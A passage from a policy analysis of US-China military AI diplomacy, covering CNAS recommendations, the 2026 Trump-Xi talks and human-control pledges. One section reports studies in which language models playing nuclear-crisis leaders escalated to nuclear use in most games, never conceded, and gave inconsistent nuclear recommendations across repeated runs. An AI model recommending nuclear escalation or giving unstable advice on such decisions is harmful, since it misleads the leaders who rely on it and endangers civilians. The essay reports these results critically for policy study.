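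This fits what happened at Minab, where some staff reportedly trusted Maven too much. Armies that use targeting software every day will find out where it fails. Operators of nuclear early warning systems get much less practice, because real attacks don't happen and false alarms are rare. Exercises can help, but they rely on simulations, just like the training data. So experience will probably make conventional AI safer sooner than nuclear AI.

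Horowitz expects a country's confidence that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack to matter more. A confident government can wait and check a warning, while one that expects to lose its missiles has a motive to automate its warning and response. If American AI became good at finding Chinese submarines, China might therefore put riskier AI into its nuclear command, where a false alarm would endanger Americans too.

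### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Experiments with language models give some idea of the advice leaders might receive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, a study from King's College London, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

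The players moved at the same time. In each turn, both assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also built in accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the player who took it knew that the escalation was unintended.

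Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of the games. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear option that the accident rule escalated to full strategic war. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

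The 95 percent figure may include games in which nobody used a weapon, because Payne counts every choice at or above the level of tactical use, and some of the higher levels are threats. The rules also favor aggression. The player who escalates further gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a model that escalates may simply be playing well. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the effect of deadlines is hard to separate from that of the scenarios that contained them. Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested.

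Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found much less nuclear use with a different study design. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of its escalation answers, but the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent of theirs.

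The two results are closer than they look because Payne counts games, and the two players made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. The rest of the gap could come from the scoring rules, the pressure of a continuing crisis, or differences between the models, since only GPT-5.2 appears in both studies.

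The inconsistency of the answers matters more to Stokes's argument than their average. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, changing the order of the options. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The study did not compare the models with human experts, who might disagree with one another just as often. But a president can ask advisers who disagree to debate the question. If a staff officer runs a prompt once and puts the answer in a briefing, the president won't know that the model might have answered differently on another run.

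## Competing and negotiating at the same time

The 2023 CNAS report combines competition and negotiation with China in nine recommendations to US policymakers:

- Constrain China's progress in AI for military and repressive purposes, boldly but narrowly.
- Keep US military AI at the cutting edge.
- Develop norms and best practices for responsible military AI, and follow them.
- Work with allies, like-minded partners and multilateral institutions.
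- Negotiate risk reduction and confidence-building measures with China on military AI.
- Keep pursuing general crisis-management mechanisms with China, despite persistent difficulties.
- Make military AI a fundamental part of diplomacy with China on nuclear weapons and strategic stability.
- Reduce other strategic risks that the speed and unpredictability of military AI could make worse.
- Give priority to intelligence on China's military AI.

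In his 2024 testimony, Stokes shortened the list to five items: limits on China, American capabilities, global norms, talks with Beijing, and intelligence. He left out the item about other strategic risks, which is a pity because Washington could act on it alone. For example, if the US military protected its headquarters and communications well enough to survive a first attack, its commanders would feel less "use or lose" pressure, whatever China did with AI.

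### How narrow is "narrow"?

Stokes approved of the US semiconductor controls, the restrictions on investment and the sanctions on organizations with ties to the PLA. He expected China to keep finding workarounds, so Washington would have to keep updating the rules. He also wanted officials to look beyond chips, because China could steal American algorithms or train models on data it had already stolen, such as the US government personnel records taken in 2015.

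Stokes never defines "narrow", but his conditions suggest what it rules out. He wants to limit military and repressive uses, so trying to keep AI out of the whole Chinese economy would go too far. He wants coordination with allies, which is a reason to avoid bans that foreign suppliers could undercut. And because most AI innovation comes from private companies, he wants controls to take account of the market. A rule that cost American chipmakers a lot of revenue but hardly affected the PLA would be self-defeating.

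By late 2026, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H200 with a license. The rules in early 2024 would have kept this second-tier AI chip out of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that it was still the most advanced chip they could buy and that they were ordering few of them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But that same week, the Commerce Department moved to tighten the controls by restricting Chinese companies' use of rented computing power in overseas data centers to get around them.

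The new restriction is hard to call narrow if it applies to any Chinese company that rents computing power abroad, even one that does no military work. But a rule that exempted commercial companies would miss much of the PLA's supply, because many of its AI contractors report no state ownership. The commercial origin of AI, which Stokes treats as a reason for restraint, is therefore also a reason for broad controls. Officials can take "narrow" as a warning against waste, but they can't use it to decide which Chinese companies to restrict.

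### A faster Pentagon and better intelligence

In 2024 Stokes thought the Pentagon's system for developing and buying technology was "still too often stuck in the 20th century". He also worried that the military services sometimes resisted major change and that AI had to compete fiercely for money. He proposed reforming acquisition and, in some cases, prioritizing funding for future capabilities over buying and operating mature ones.

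Retiring a ship early to pay for software weakens deterrence today. Stokes wants to balance this against what the United States will need in five to 15 years, but he doesn't say how. Slow adoption is also less of a worry since US forces used AI in major campaigns in the wars of 2026, and the Minab strike suggests that the Pentagon needs better checks at least as much as it needs speed.

Better intelligence would help with both halves of his policy. Washington can't aim its controls well without knowing which systems the PLA is close to fielding, and a government that overestimates its rival may rush its own AI into service. Stokes wants analysts to track China's access to useful data as well as its weapons. Russia, for example, has collected data from its combat systems in Ukraine and Syria that could help China train AI for combat.

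### What the talks would cover

Stokes suggested three early topics for talks with China. One was a "risk hierarchy", a ranking of military AI uses by how dangerous they are. Maintenance software would presumably come near the bottom and nuclear launch at the top. In a crisis, each government would have a better idea of what the other finds most threatening, which could prevent some inadvertent escalation. But the ranking wouldn't help with the danger Stokes considers most likely, that many small improvements will shift the military balance, because each improvement would look harmless.

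He also proposed exchanging selected information about test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV), the checks a military runs before it trusts a system. If an American drone loses its signal and strays into Chinese airspace, Chinese officers may find it easier to believe it malfunctioned when they know how the US military tests for lost signals and what the drone should do next. But if the United States has persuaded China that its testing is excellent, China may be less willing to believe that a real accident was an accident. The exchange has to be selective because an enemy can use test results to learn how to defeat a system.

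The other topic was how to implement the principle of human control over nuclear use. In a crisis, a credible promise of human control would assure each side that a false alarm in the other's software couldn't launch missiles by itself. The promise wouldn't cover the information leaders receive.

In a May 2026 article for CNAS, Stokes and Remler proposed going further. They wanted Trump and Xi to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons and then have working-level experts decide what the promise means in practice. That would be most useful before a crisis, since officials can't settle definitions while missiles are on alert.

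They also wanted the talks to cover conventional weapons and to explore whether new technology requires different rules of engagement. A rule for drone ships might set a minimum distance and say who may approach a damaged vessel. It is harder to write a rule for their other example, an AI system that launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. A quick explanation might stop the victim from retaliating, but the attacker would have to admit to the attack.

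Stokes and Remler hope the two countries could agree on norms over time. They would start from the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding principles that the United States launched in 2023. Forty-seven states had endorsed it by early 2024, and by May 2026 the United States had the support of 54 other countries. Stokes and Remler suggest that Trump and Xi refresh the principles and let their militaries work out the details. Beijing may not want to start from an American text, because it has promoted its own Global AI Governance Initiative since October 2023.

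Stokes has modest expectations for talks because he expects the rivalry to continue. He and Remler think talks can at best help prevent AI from causing a crisis and help leaders stop a crisis from growing into a war.

These proposals are mostly confidence-building measures, which Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. She distinguishes them from arms control. The dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026, for example, would not limit either side's innovation or change the balance of AI power. Such measures suit Stokes's purpose because he wants the United States to keep its lead, so he can only offer China measures that do not reduce it. This restriction also limits what China gains by agreeing.

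### From Woodside to Washington

Official talks began when President Biden met Xi in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the American account, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks. Officials held those talks in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their AI industry.

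In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first concrete result, and it followed a year of what Stokes and Remler call "grinding diplomacy". Progress then stopped. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the leaders didn't discuss it in depth, and there had been no further talks by May 2026.

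Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent suggested that AI might be on the agenda. In September, the two countries agreed to set up a formal dialogue. Lonergan recounts that US officials proposed it when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

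The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two sides had agreed on the new name, but Xinhua still wrote "artificial intelligence". More importantly, Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents were severe enough to report through the incident channel. Two days before the leaders met again in November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) added that public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

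### What the November meeting produced

Bessent described his hopes for the November meeting in a speech in New York on November 10. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models. Stokes proposed a similar TEVV exchange, but for military systems rather than AI models in general.

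Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He listed this among the trip's main achievements.

Washington says the agreement covers military AI, but China's official account doesn't confirm this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as calling for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but doesn't mention military AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on November 28 that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Neither Xinhua nor the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried describes a separate session of the new dialogue.

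Bessent's version wouldn't require much even if China accepted it. He didn't define "major" or "involved". A general who approves a war plan is involved in launching the operation, even if software then chooses every target. The strike on the school in Minab would probably have met this standard, since people reviewed the target list.

Here is how the autumn's results compare with what Stokes and Remler requested in May:

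| Their proposal | Result by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reaffirm human control of nuclear use | General statements about human control of AI, and Bessent's account of a rule for major military operations |
| Hold working-level talks on AI in nuclear operations | Not mentioned in the accounts of either summit cited here |
| Extend the talks to conventional weapons | Apparently included in Bessent's rule, without details |
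| Explore rules for encounters between AI-enabled systems | An incident channel, with no public sign that it covers weapons |
| Develop norms through military-to-military talks | A plan to share testing methods for advanced models, announced by the Treasury |

Stokes and Remler had called military AI the "most tractable" AI issue between the two countries, because both want to avoid unintended escalation. They expected distrust and commercial rivalry to hinder progress on other AI issues. In September the governments nevertheless started with a general dialogue on AI risks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the preparatory exchanges were part of consultations on trade and the economy. Finance officials may have found it easier to discuss accidents with AI models than generals would find discussing their weapons. If so, a shared interest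 in avoiding war is not enough to make military AI easy to negotiate.

Trump may also have little interest in developing norms. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen he opposed global rules that could constrain AI. Voluntary military principles differ from global regulation, but he would still have to be willing to promote them.

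### Three objections that Stokes answers

Stokes and Remler argue that diplomacy can also carry firm messages, in reply to some critics who say that talks encourage Washington to accommodate Beijing. If American officials explain how the United States would respond to a particular act, China is less likely to do it by mistake or in the hope of getting away with it. This is a good argument for talks between militaries but a weaker one for summits, where leaders also discuss trade and Taiwan and Beijing could ask for a concession on another issue in return for progress on AI.

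Others expect any agreement to constrain the United States more than China. Stokes and Remler answer that Washington already has a policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible conduct without giving up capabilities. But this doesn't address the critics' concern that the two sides won't comply equally. American journalists and members of Congress can expose a broken promise by the Pentagon, and nobody can do the same to the PLA. A better reply is that the United States would lose very little by adopting the measures Stokes proposes, even if China ignored them. That would change if he asked for limits on the weapons themselves.

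The third objection is that China has broken such promises before. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through cyberattacks to help its companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by late 2018 US officials were accusing China of violating the deal. Stokes and Remler accept that this record is "cause for vigilance". They could have added that China's incentives are different here, because it profits from stolen designs even after promising not to steal them but gains nothing from an accidental war.

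### Chip controls and untested promises

Stokes says less about whether the competitive half of his policy could spoil the talks. In Geneva in 2024, China complained about US restrictions, and the new curbs came in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The analysts in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), an article by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, expect those curbs to test the détente. So far the curbs haven't stopped it. Xi still met Trump, and Bessent said that competition over AI wouldn't affect the military agreement.

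The harm may instead be that China shares less. Stokes wants the PLA to exchange information about how it tests AI, but he also wants US intelligence to learn more about the PLA's AI so that Washington can constrain it. A Chinese officer could reasonably suspect that the US would use anything the PLA shared for that purpose. Keeping the controls narrow might reduce that suspicion, but probably not by much, because the controls Stokes supports most strongly are aimed at the PLA.

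He also doesn't fully answer the worry that unverified measures could fail when they matter most. Lonergan points out that the September agreement has no mechanism for verification or enforcement. She compares it with Cold War confidence-building measures but warns that the geopolitics and the technology are different now.

Two Cold War measures show what such steps can do. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after their messages had traveled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required their warships to keep clear of one another and not to simulate attacks. Their navies then met regularly to discuss violations.

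A hotline only works if someone answers it. After the United States shot down the Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said that China's defense minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials could ignore an AI incident channel too, especially if they didn't yet know what their own system had done. The channel might make things worse if Washington took the silence as a sign of hostile intent. In 2023, Stokes and his co-authors acknowledged "persistent challenges" with crisis mechanisms but recommended continuing to pursue them.

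Under the agreement on incidents at sea, an American captain could see whether a Soviet destroyer was keeping its distance. Washington and Beijing have chosen to begin with a promise to keep humans involved in the use of AI, which is harder to check because a captain cannot see whether a person or a program is steering a drone ship. Rules about distance, signals and the recovery of wrecks would be easier to check because each navy could judge the other's compliance from its own sensors.
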